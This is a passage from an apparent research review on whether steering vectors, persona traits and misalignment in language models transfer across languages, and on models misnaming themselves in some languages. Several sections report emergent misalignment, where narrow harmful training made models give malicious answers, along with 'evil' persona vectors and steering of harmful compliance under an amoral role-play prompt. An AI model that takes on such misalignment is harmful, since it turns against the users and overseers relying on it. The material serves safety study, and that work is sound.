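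Native speakers haven't checked the translations, and repeating the runs can't reveal translation errors. Yoo and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the judge model's, which is a concern because judge models can be much less reliable in languages with little training text.

Languages with vocabularies unlike English tended to have axes unlike the English one, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for web text. To check whether answer length affected the trend in the default states, the researchers kept only the first 96 tokens of every default answer and found the same trend.

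Tokenization is a more serious problem. Qwen splits text in rare languages into more and shorter tokens, and averaging over many word fragments may capture an answer's persona less clearly. Tokens per character correlated more strongly with the cosine (−0.875) than web text did (0.774). When Yoo and colleagues included both in one statistical model, both remained significant for direction, with similar weights (0.485 for web text and −0.429 for tokens), but only web text remained significant for length. Some of the difference in direction may thus come from how the model splits up words rather than from the persona it has learned.

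The best reason to think the differences are more than measurement error comes from comparing the two extraction methods. In low-resource languages, the average cosine with the English axis is 0.577 for the Assistant Axis and 0.604 for the persona vector. If everything else in these directions were unrelated error, their cosine with each other would be about 0.577 × 0.604, or 0.35, but it is 0.596. Both methods therefore find much the same departure from English, at least on average. That departure could be a real difference in the model's assistant, or it could come from translation or tokenization, because both methods work with the same language and probably with much of the same translated material.

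### The same trait under different personas

Directions for character can change even when the language stays the same. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that when researchers told a model to take on various personas, the vector they extracted for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially, and steering with the different versions led to different behavior. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an even larger change. Using a direction that separates true statements from false ones early in a conversation could give the opposite classification by the end, mainly for statements related to the conversation. This fits the idea that the model had taken on a role in which those statements counted as true.

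A direction can also keep its function while responding to different things. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose repeatedly between two tasks and worked out from these choices how much it preferred each task. Using only the default assistant, they then found a direction in the residual stream that predicts this preference. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones along this direction under the default assistant, but harmful tasks scored higher when they told the model to be evil.

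The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a direction that recorded only what the assistant likes would have predicted the evil persona's preferences slightly backward. The direction's predictions instead had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's actual preferences, which is weak but has the right sign. Steering gave stronger evidence. Across six personas, pushing one task up and the other down along this direction moved the chance that the model chose the favored task from about 5% to about 95%. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) interprets such results as a sign that the representations themselves may be relative to the persona, with no neutral judgment beneath them.

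Gilg and colleagues found little of this sharing in Qwen3.5-122B, a larger model, when they tested a sadistic persona that came from additional training instead of an instruction. The direction from the default assistant predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences, and vice versa. They suggest that larger models may keep their personas more separate. The way the persona arose may matter too. A model's Swahili assistant also comes from training rather than an instruction, so the Qwen result may be a closer parallel to differences between languages than the Gemma result.

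These findings make it harder to compare traits across languages. If the honesty vectors from English and Swahili have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the model may represent honesty differently in Swahili, or its default Swahili persona may differ from its English one and change the honesty vector as a role-play instruction would in English. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could use an English instruction to move the model as far from the assistant end as it is by default in Swahili, then extract the English honesty vector again. If the new vector's cosine similarity with the original English vector were also about 0.6, the shift in persona could be enough to explain the difference.

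## Whether a trait changed in one language changes in others

A developer who uses English examples to make a model flatter people less will want to know whether its Swahili replies flatter less too. A transfer test measures this directly. The researcher changes a trait using material in one language, then checks whether it also changed in another. The cosine similarity between the English and Swahili flattery directions isn't enough to show this, because quite different directions can have similar effects.

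### The comparisons a transfer test needs

Suppose a model's Chinese replies score 20 out of 100 for flattery. A researcher computes a flattery vector from English replies and adds it while the model writes Chinese, and the score rises to 50. That rise means little without two more measurements. A vector computed from Chinese replies shows how large a change the method can produce in Chinese at all. A random vector of the same length shows how much any push of that size raises the score, perhaps by making the text so odd that the judge misreads it. If the Chinese vector takes the score to 60 and the random one to 22, then

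retained effect = (change from English vector − change from random vector) ÷ (change from Chinese vector − change from random vector)

or (30 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2), about 74%. If the random vector does nothing, the other two results can combine in four ways.

| English vector in Chinese | Chinese vector in Chinese | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model can use the English direction in Chinese |
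| Fails | Works | The model needs a different direction in Chinese |
| Works | Fails | The Chinese vector is a poor measurement |
| Fails | Fails | The model expresses the trait badly in Chinese, or the push or the judge is at fault |

The starting level matters as well. If 90% of a model's Chinese replies already flatter the user, a rate of 92% after steering may look like successful transfer, although almost nothing has changed. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, deals with this by dividing the change by the room that was left:

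normalized effect = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

In the flattery example this gives 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 0.2. A rise from 20% to 92% would give 0.9.

### How much of the effect carries over

*PRISM* (2026) used this kind of design on models that can operate other software. The researchers computed a direction for a behavior in each of five languages and tested each direction in all five, which gave 20 cases where a direction from one language was tested in another. Pushing the model along the direction made the behavior more common in all 20 cases for a Qwen and a Ministral model, and in 19 for a Llama model. The table compares the average change in these cases, in percentage points, with the change in the language the direction came from.

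| Model and aim | Same language | Another language | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, more of the behavior | +59.4 | +63.7 | 107% |
| Llama, more of the behavior | +24.3 | +13.8 | 57% |
| Llama, less of the behavior | −44.4 | −20.0 | 45% |

Ministral also kept its effect in other languages, but the effect was only about 5 or 6 points to begin with.

Llama's directions worked in their own languages, so the model could show or drop the behavior in all five. Weak ability therefore can't be the main reason that about half of the effect disappeared across languages. Some of what Llama uses must differ between languages, while Qwen seems to use much the same direction in all of them.

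The cosine similarity between two languages' directions partly predicted how well a trait change transferred between them. Portuguese and Spanish had the most similar directions in all three models, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.95, and transfer was strongest between them. Similarity did not predict which models showed larger effects. Ministral's directions were the most alike, with an average cosine of 0.90, but had the smallest effects, because the researchers could only steer that model weakly.

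Yoo and colleagues tested whether steering the assistant persona transfers between languages in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, along with an instruction to play an amoral character, and steered it along the Assistant Axis for that language, the English axis or a random direction. They scaled the steering to the typical size of the residual stream activations in the request's language.

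Without steering, the model gave clearly harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Strong steering toward the assistant end of the axis lowered this to 22.9%. The English axis worked almost as well as each language's own axis. The own-language axis did 1.8 points better at one of the weaker settings, and the difference was not statistically significant at the other positive settings.

The English axis transfers better than the geometry would suggest. Its average cosine with the axes of other languages is 0.743. If the effect depended only on how far a push moves the stream along a language's own axis, the English axis would have lost roughly a quarter of the 28-point improvement, or about 7 points. Probably the component that the axes share produces most of the improvement, and the rest of each axis has more to do with style or other matters that don't affect harmful answers. When the push was away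 from the assistant, a language's own axis had 2.1 points more effect on average than the English axis. That difference is small, but so was the total effect in this direction (6.6 points at one setting), so the English axis may have lost a substantial part of it.

### Evil vectors transfer better one way than the other

How well a character trait transfers may also depend on which language the vector comes from. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric*, studied persona vectors for "evil". According to a summary by Yoo and colleagues, these vectors transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages.

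Cosine similarity can't explain a difference between English-to-Swahili and Swahili-to-English transfer, because the cosine between the English and Swahili vectors is the same in either order.

Differences in vector length could make an English evil vector affect Swahili more than a Swahili one affects English. In Qwen3-32B, the assistant persona vectors are about twice as long in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. If evil vectors follow the same pattern and a researcher adds them unscaled, a Swahili vector shifts the model's activations in English only about half as far as an English vector shifts them in Swahili. Scaling every vector to the same length would remove this difference.

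The quality of the vectors could also matter. A model that plays characters poorly in Swahili will produce weak examples of evil replies, so the resulting vector will contain less of the trait and more of everything else. A researcher could test this by computing an English vector from equally few and equally weak examples. If that vector also transferred badly, the asymmetry would come from how the vectors were measured and would be little evidence of how the model represents evil in Swahili.

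The third possibility is that the model represents the languages differently. High-resource languages may connect well to a shared representation of malice, so their vectors capture it, while a vector from a low-resource language may capture mainly features specific to that language, which have no effect in others.

The size and even the direction of the asymmetry can also depend on how the researcher scores transfer. The table shows made-up increases in an evil score.

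| Vector | Increase in English | Increase in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 30 |
| Swahili | 20 | 20 |

In raw points, transfer from English to Swahili is better than the reverse, at 30 against 20. It is much better relative to the effect of the target language's own vector, since the English vector has 150% of the Swahili vector's effect in Swahili, and the Swahili vector has 33% of the English vector's effect in English. But transfer from Swahili to English is better relative to each vector's effect in its own language, because the Swahili vector keeps all of its effect in English, while the English vector keeps 50% of its effect in Swahili. A claim that one direction is better should therefore specify the baseline. *PRISM* largely avoids this problem in its averages because each of its five languages is the source and the target equally often.

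*Donors and Recipients* (2025) examined how training a model on one task or language affects its performance on others, and found that successful transfer depends mainly on how receptive the target is. The same update could produce very different gains in different languages, though a language in which the model starts out poorly may simply have more room to improve. The study measured only task performance, so it's not clear that a language that benefits from training on arithmetic or translation elsewhere would also pick up a malicious trait.

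### Personality trained on English dialogue

Steering leaves the model's weights alone, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, changed the weights themselves. They used 100,000 English dialogues that express high or low levels of the "Big Five" personality traits, which psychologists use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions). They trained ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each trait at each level, and computed

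personality vector = weights after personality training − weights before

This vector has one number for every weight in the model, so it is a different kind of object from a direction in the residual stream.

They then added these vectors to a Korean and a Chinese model, both of which other developers had made from Llama 3.1 8B. The common origin matters, because a change to one particular weight would mean nothing in a model whose weights had developed separately. For Korean, the formula was

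merged model = Llama + 0.6 × (Korean model − Llama) + 1.4 × personality vector

with a step that randomly drops some of the changes and enlarges the rest, to reduce interference between the two additions. Each model answered the questions of a personality test in ordinary prose, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the score with the "low" vector, the score with no personality vector and the score with the "high" vector. In the Llama column, the outer figures come from the personality-trained models themselves.

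| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Korean model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 / 4.24 / 5.00 | 3.10 / 4.46 / 4.60 | 3.20 / 3.32 / 4.90 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 / 3.65 / 4.89 | 2.38 / 4.00 / 3.38 | 2.11 / 3.20 / 4.67 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 / 2.80 / 4.48 | 3.00 / 3.15 / 4.44 | 2.13 / 2.25 / 3.75 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 / 4.24 / 4.69 | 2.56 / 3.89 / 4.33 | 2.22 / 3.11 / 4.22 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 / 2.57 / 4.38 | 2.25 / 2.58 / 3.13 | 2.00 / 1.43 / 4.00 |

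The score moved in the intended direction in 18 of the 20 cases. The exceptions were the Korean model, which scored lower on conscientiousness with the vector for high conscientiousness, and the Chinese model, which scored higher on neuroticism with the vector for low neuroticism.

Both exceptions make sense if the vectors contain something besides the trait. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in English. Subtracting a "low" vector lowered the score for all five traits, when it should have raised it, and the models also started saying things like "an AI has no feelings". All ten vectors seem to include a general habit of talking like a person with a personality, probably because the training dialogues are written that way. That habit could raise or lower a score regardless of the trait.

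The gap between "high" and "low" is a better measure of transfer than the change from the original score, because the general part is in both vectors and largely cancels out. On average, the gap is 2.78 points in the English-trained models, 1.98 in the Chinese model and 1.32 in the Korean one. The Chinese gap is about 71% of the English gap and the Korean gap about 47%, although the Korean merge used the personality vector at 1.4 times its normal strength. The "high" version scored above the "low" version for every trait in both languages, and random damage to the weights would be unlikely to produce that result in all ten comparisons.

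It is unclear why the Korean effect is so much smaller. Sun and colleagues didn't train a personality on Korean dialogues, so there is no own-language result for comparison. Training on Korean dialogues might have produced a gap of 2.8 points, or only 1.4. The merged Korean model also keeps only 60% of its Korean training, which moves it back toward the original Llama. A different test, such as having the model give advice or decline an invitation, would help show whether the personality appears outside a personality questionnaire.

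Even with these gaps, the experiment adds something that steering can't, because English training determined which weights changed, without any Korean or Chinese dialogues. The changes still affected replies in both languages, so some of the weights responsible for personality in English also influence replies in Korean and Chinese.

### Harmful training in one language

Sun and colleagues set out to change personality, but a broad change of character can also be a side effect of training. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. In the original case, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after being trained on deliberately insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under many other conditions, including in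 models trained to reason.

*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether misalignment learned in one language spreads to others. The researchers trained Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text. The models became misaligned in all eight languages tested (English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba), but to different degrees. The researchers also found what appears to be a shared direction for misalignment inside the network. Transfer was strongest in the languages whose internal representations overlapped most with that direction.

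This fits the idea of a shared core that is easier to reach from some languages than from others. English training would strengthen the shared direction, and each language would show the misalignment to the extent that its processing feeds into or reads from that direction. The pattern could also arise because the model writes some languages badly. Its answers in those languages may be too confused to count as malicious, and its representations in them may overlap less with everything, including the misalignment direction. With only eight languages, one of them the training language, it would be hard to separate these explanations by correlation alone. Harmful training in Yoruba would help distinguish them. If it produced strong misalignment in Yoruba, that would show the model is capable of it, and weak transfer from English would then point to a weak connection between the two languages.

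Refusal shows a related pattern. Its directions are close to parallel among languages in which a model is well aligned, but Ivanova found that transfer fails from some poorly aligned languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found little of the English signal in most of their tests of four African languages.

### Usable in both languages, or used in both

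If an English flattery vector makes a model's Chinese more flattering, the later layers must respond to that direction while the model writes Chinese. But the model might not use that direction when it flatters someone in Chinese without the vector. It might instead use a separate Chinese direction that affects the same parts of the later layers.

Even within a single language, models can learn different directions that have similar effects. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction taken from one misaligned version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This direction could reduce misbehavior in other versions that had learned to misbehave from different data. But when the researchers trained another version with a minimal change to its weights, it learned a direction almost at right angles to the first (cosine 0.04), though the two had converging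 effects later in the network. So a direction that reduces misbehavior in several versions doesn't show that every misaligned version depends on it in the same way.

Steering can also move the residual stream much further than ordinary text does, so its effects may reveal little about how the model normally works. For example, the casual style direction that worked in nine languages can make the model write casual Georgian, but this doesn't show that a casual Georgian message normally activates that direction.

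Two further measurements would help test whether the model uses the English direction when it flatters in Chinese without intervention. The first compares flattering and non-flattering Chinese replies from the unaltered model to see whether the stream points further along the English direction in the flattering ones. The second removes that direction from the stream while the model writes Chinese. If flattery drops, and removing a random direction doesn't have the same effect, the model was relying on the English direction or on something that overlaps with it.

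Measuring ordinary replies requires closely matched examples. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) illustrates the risk of poor matching with classifiers trained in English to recognize harmful requests from a model's internal states. When the harmless requests came from an unrelated source, the classifiers also worked well in low-resource languages. The researchers then used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones on the surface, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program rather than a person. Their score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harder examples lowered this score by the following amounts.

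| Language group | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.003 |
| High-resource | 0.017 |
| Mid-resource | 0.042 |
| Low-resource | 0.276 |

In the low-resource languages, much of the apparent transfer evidently came from features such as topic or wording. A flattery direction could also pass an easy test by tracking those features.

Transfer through training is somewhat better evidence that a model normally uses a shared mechanism, because the changed model runs without outside intervention. But training on English can either strengthen a mechanism that already serves many languages or build a new one in layers that all languages pass through. If a model becomes malicious in Hindi after harmful English training, it now has a shared mechanism for malice. Finding out whether it already had one requires experiments on the model from before that training.

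### When a trait fails to transfer

If the trait doesn't change in another language, the result is even harder to interpret, because the model may be bad at expressing the trait in that language, as Qwen3-8B was with figures of speech in Bengali. Traits such as dry humor or tactful honesty take skill to express, and a model may have the right internal signal but lack that skill.

The usual check is to test a vector computed from the model's replies in the target language, but this only works if the model can show the trait in that language. Qwen3-32B, for example, was much worse at playing characters in low-resource languages. If a model can't show the trait well in Swahili, the English and Swahili vectors may both fail there, and the researcher learns almost nothing about whether the two languages share the same machinery.

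A plain instruction is an extra check that doesn't depend on any vector. The researcher tells the model in Swahili to flatter the user and has native speakers rate the replies. If they find the replies flattering, the model can express the trait in Swahili. A failure of the English vector at several strengths would then be evidence that the model represents flattery differently in the two languages. If the speakers see no flattery, the experiment should wait for a model that can flatter in Swahili.

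## The name and personality a model presents in each language

Customers can see whether an assistant gives the right name and what sort of character it seems to have. Researchers can test both by asking the same questions in several languages, even for commercial models whose weights are secret. These tests measure the model's answers, not its internal workings.

### Asking 190 models who they are

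In 2026, the researcher who ran the survey, in which a Claude model called itself Qwen, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?" Each model answered every question five times in each of eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. This produced 320 answers per model. The models received no system prompt, the hidden text in which a company usually tells a model its name and task.

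About 8% of all answers gave another model's name, and about 60% of the models did this at least once. Even a model that gets its name wrong only 0.3% of the time has a 62% chance of at least one error in 320 answers. The median model made this error in at most three answers (less than 1%), so a minority of models produced most of the errors.

Overall, models gave a wrong name least often in English and most often in Japanese, but some models differed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave one in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Opus 4.8 also made significantly more errors on Google's cloud platform than on Anthropic's own service, though it should be the same model on both.

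### Why the name might depend on the language

Models may give the wrong name in some languages because of the web text in each language. In recent Chinese text, AI assistants that introduce themselves are often DeepSeek or Qwen, so a model trained to predict that text may lean toward those names. If so, models from different companies should make similar errors in the same language.

A model can also pick up another model's name through distillation. Companies sometimes train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some of those outputs may contain the stronger model's name. The wrong name should then mostly be the same one, and it should appear in whatever languages the outputs were in, including English. Moonshot's Kimi models fit this pattern well. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time, and K2.5 has introduced itself as Claude in reply to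 "hi".

Or the developer may have taught the model its name mainly in one or two languages. The model should then answer correctly in those languages and do worse in others, as the Qwen2.5 models did.

| Explanation | Where errors should be most common | Expected wrong names | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Languages in which other assistants are prominent | Different in each language | Claude Opus 4.8 |
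| Another model's outputs | Languages of the copied outputs | Mostly one | Kimi K2 and K2.5 |
| Thin identity training | Languages with little of that training | Any name, or none | Qwen2.5 |

These causes can work together. If a model has hardly learned its name in Korean, web text or copied outputs may determine which name it gives. Those two causes are hard to separate because the web now contains many answers written by other models.

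### Tests of newer models

ZenMux, a company that sells access to models, asked 48 models in ten languages who they are and collected 50,700 answers. According to ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, 84.5% of the answers were correct and 8.2% named another company. In the rest, the model refused or gave no usable identity.

Sixteen of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen3.7-Max, answered correctly every time in all ten languages. The accuracy of the others depended heavily on the language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

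| Model | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 67 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 95 | 99 | 71 | 100 | 87 |
| Tencent hy3-preview | 59 | 98 | 65 | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 47 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The two Chinese columns make web text the most likely explanation for Opus 4.8's results. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. The model gave its name correctly in traditional characters but failed to do so a third of the time in simplified ones, most often calling itself DeepSeek instead. Thin identity training is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic probably didn't teach the name more thoroughly in Korean or traditional Chinese than in simplified Chinese. Verma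 and colleagues' experiment with Hindi suggests that script also matters inside the model.

Tencent's model looks more like a case of too little training on its identity. It almost always identified itself correctly in simplified Chinese, and its wrong answers in other languages named many companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Russia's Yandex. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77% of all its answers, while the earlier DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 97% of the time. Web text is unlikely to have changed enough between the two versions to explain the drop, so the cause was probably a change in how DeepSeek trained the model.

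A model can score low without giving a wrong name. GPT-5.5 was right in only 66% of its English answers, but ZenMux recorded no case in which it named another company. Comparisons between languages also depend on which models are tested. In these tests, simplified Chinese had the highest average score (90.7%) and Korean the lowest (80.7%), with English at 87.6%. But 28 of the 48 models come from Chinese companies, which probably put more effort into teaching a model its name in Chinese.

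Most people who use a company's own app would not see these errors. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that the web versions of several models appeared to have system prompts that state their identity. A version of GPT-4o accessed through the developer interface gave confused answers about its identity, particularly when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was. Tests without a system prompt are therefore better for studying what a model learned in training than for estimating what customers see.

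### A right name with a borrowed manner

A model can also state its own name but write like another model. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models can recognize who wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. The paper cites a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

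In ZenMux's tests, however, the closely related Kimi K3.1 Pro gave its own name every time, and two versions of GLM-5.3 did so more than 98% of the time. A developer can apparently correct the name a model gives without removing its borrowed manner.

### Admitting to being an AI

Whether a model admits to being an AI seems to depend much less on language. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses questions that people wrote or spoke in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and French. The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and asked directly whether it was an AI. The 17 text models admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time.

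In the text tests, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in the answers and the choice of model for 18%. Language accounted for only 1% to 3% across the text and speech tests. One reason for the contrast with names may be that "I'm an AI" is true of every assistant, so a model that learns to say it from another model's outputs or from web text is still correct.

The small effect of language is an average over models, so it could hide large effects in a few of them. In ZenMux's data, the average scores for the ten languages are all between 81% and 91%, but the Tencent model's scores range from 1% to 98%. The five languages in *RealityTest* also all have many speakers, so the result may not hold for a language such as Yoruba.

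### The mechanism behind the name

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced how a model produces its own name in two languages. The closest work looks at other parts of how a model describes itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that become active when someone asks the model about itself. Some represent common ideas about AI, such as the danger it might pose to humans. The paper says it "remains unclear" how the model uses these features.

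Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found a direction for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Eight small models made such disclaimers in 53% of their answers to questions about themselves. The rate fell to 36% when Maczan removed the chat template, the fixed markers that mark where each message starts and ends, so a model's account of itself depends partly on the format of the conversation.

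Maczan then computed a mean-difference direction in three of the models. Adding it raised the rate of disclaimers by an average of 21 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the rate by about 16. The evidence is weak for Qwen 2.5 7B, where subtracting the direction lowered the rate by 10 points but adding a random direction lowered it by 25. Maczan didn't compare languages or study the name a model gives.

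Qwen2.5 would be a good model for such a comparison, because its weights are public and it reliably writes its correct name in Chinese but not in Korean. A researcher could record the residual stream just before the model writes its name in Chinese and insert it at the same point in a Korean answer. If the model then wrote Qwen as its name, its later layers could evidently produce the right name in Korean, and the failure would be in retrieving it. Since the inserted stream would also carry information about Chinese, the researcher would need to check that the rest of the answer stayed in Korean.

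### Personality scores in English and Japanese

Personality is harder to score than a name, because no single answer is correct. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 converse with another AI agent in English and Japanese. They gave it one of six personality instructions (a high level of one Big Five trait, or none), one of three roles (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and one of three styles (emotional, rational or unspecified). They ran 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in each language, a total of 1,080 per language.

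Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the model's personality in each dialogue from 1 to 5. For each trait, Nagao and colleagues averaged the ratings within each combination and computed

typical difference = √(average over the 54 combinations of (English score − Japanese score)²)

A second rater, OpenAI's o3-mini, also scored the English dialogues. The table compares the effect of changing the language with that of changing the rater.

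| Trait | English and Japanese, same rater | English only, two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

For openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, the language made less difference than the choice of rater. Only neuroticism varied clearly more between languages than between raters. The difference was largest for a chat partner with an emotional style but no personality instruction, and for a salesperson with a neurotic personality and a rational style. Both seemed more neurotic in English than in Japanese.

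These gaps may come from the rater rather than from GPT-5.2. Nagao and colleagues used the same English instructions to rate both languages, and they acknowledge that this could bias the Japanese scores. Gemini might score emotional English as anxious but give the same anxiety a lower score in Japanese. The second rater scored only the English dialogues, so its scores can't rule this out. People fluent in both languages could check by rating a sample of each. Using Gemini to score a second batch of English dialogues would also show how much two sets differ by chance.

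Style makes the scores harder to interpret. Across all roles, the instruction to be emotional or rational accounted for about 41% of the variation in conscientiousness scores, while the instruction to be conscientious accounted for only 7%. If ordinary Japanese service language sounds more restrained than the English equivalent, a rater could score the Japanese salesperson's personality differently because of wording alone.

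Even so, the profiles were broadly similar in both languages. The internal differences that Yoo and colleagues measured in Qwen3-32B's assistant persona do not necessarily produce an obviously different personality, but nobody has measured both the internal differences and the personality profiles in the same model.

### Opinions in four Swiss languages

A model's opinions can also shift with the language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, a Claude model on 93.8% and a Mistral model on 50%.

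Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with very few speakers. It also refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as no would lower the Romansh figure to about 48%.

A model that gives the same answer to most questions will often agree across languages by chance. Grok voted the same way in all four languages on 83% of the proposals, but it voted no most of the time in every language. Four unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of yes and no would agree about 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, which voted yes on nearly half the proposals, chance agreement would be about 13%, so its consistency is much stronger evidence of a stable opinion.

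### The language of the question and the user's country

The language of a question may also suggest where the user lives. If a model gives different advice in Hindi and English, it may be expressing different values, or it may be adapting to a user it infers is Indian. Jeripity Venkata tried to separate these explanations in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026).

The audit used ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave a degree one's parents chose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in English or in the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly focused on family and community) to 5 (strongly individualist). The table gives averages over the three models for six countries. In English with no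 country stated, the average was 4.23.

| Country | Local language, no country stated | Local language, country stated | English, country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

The last two columns are the best test of a stable character, because the user's country is the same and only the language differs. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* argues that a model should keep the same stance on cultural questions in this situation. Across the nine countries outside the United States, the average scores were almost equal, at 3.74 in the local language and 3.71 in English. Adding the country to a question in the local language had a larger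 effect, lowering the average from 3.94 to 3.74.

The near-equality arises partly because some models' scores moved in opposite directions. With the country stated, using the local language instead of English lowered Claude's score by 0.14 (p = 0.017) and raised Gemini's by 0.14 (p = 0.034). Neither difference is quite significant after a standard correction for testing three models. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, but that model's increase is too close to Gemini's to support such a sharp contrast between the two.

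Hindi is an exception to the weak effect of language. Even when the user named no country, the Hindi answers scored 3.15, close to the 3.05 for English questions from users who said they were from India. The models may have treated Hindi itself as a sign that the user was Indian. Jeripity Venkata also suggests that formal Hindi may simply sound more deferential. The questions were machine translations, which could have changed their tone.

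The scoring is another possible source of error, because the instructions told the judges which country each user came from. A judge might expect advice for an Indian user to focus on the family and score it accordingly. The Nigerian results provide a partial check, because the questions that didn't mention a country were the same English questions used for the American version, but the judges were told the users were Nigerian. The average was 4.17 for the Nigerian version and 4.23 for the American one, so knowing the country made little difference there. The same check isn't possible for Hindi, because the judges also had to read answers in a different language.

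## What the findings imply for a consistent persona

If a company uses English training examples to make its assistant flatter customers less, the effect on its replies in Chinese or Swahili depends on how much internal machinery the model shares between languages. The extent of the damage from any harmful English examples also depends on this.

### What each arrangement predicts

If one mechanism produces flattery in every language, a correction made in English reaches all of them. The company could also use English tests to predict how the assistant behaves in other languages, but one batch of bad English data could harm its behavior in every language. If each language has its own mechanism, harmful English training affects only English, but so does the correction, and English tests can't detect a fault that exists only in Swahili.

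A simple formula describes the case in between, a shared core with language-specific settings:

flattery in a language = offset + gain × strength of the core

The table gives invented flattery scores before and after English training. The offset is the flattery that comes from the language's own parts, and the gain is how strongly the core affects replies in that language. In the last row, the training cuts the core's strength from 40 to 20. The offset and gain are 0 and 1 for English, 5 and 0.8 for Chinese, and 30 and 0.4 for Swahili.

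| Arrangement | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | 40 → 20 | 40 → 20 | 40 → 20 |
| Separate mechanisms | 40 → 20 | 37 → 37 | 46 → 46 |
| Shared core with language-specific settings | 40 → 20 | 37 → 21 | 46 → 38 |

With a shared core, the assistant has the same kind of character in every language but shows it more strongly in some than in others. A company that checked only English and Chinese would wrongly think the correction had worked in every language. Even removing the core completely would leave a score of 30 in Swahili, so lowering that score further would require Swahili examples.

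Much of the evidence on transfer fits the last row best. Misalignment and personality traits learned from English text spread to other languages, but unevenly. The settings may also differ between traits. A model could have a high gain for malice in Swahili and a low one for humor, so a company can't assume that a result for one trait holds for another.

### A monitor with an English threshold

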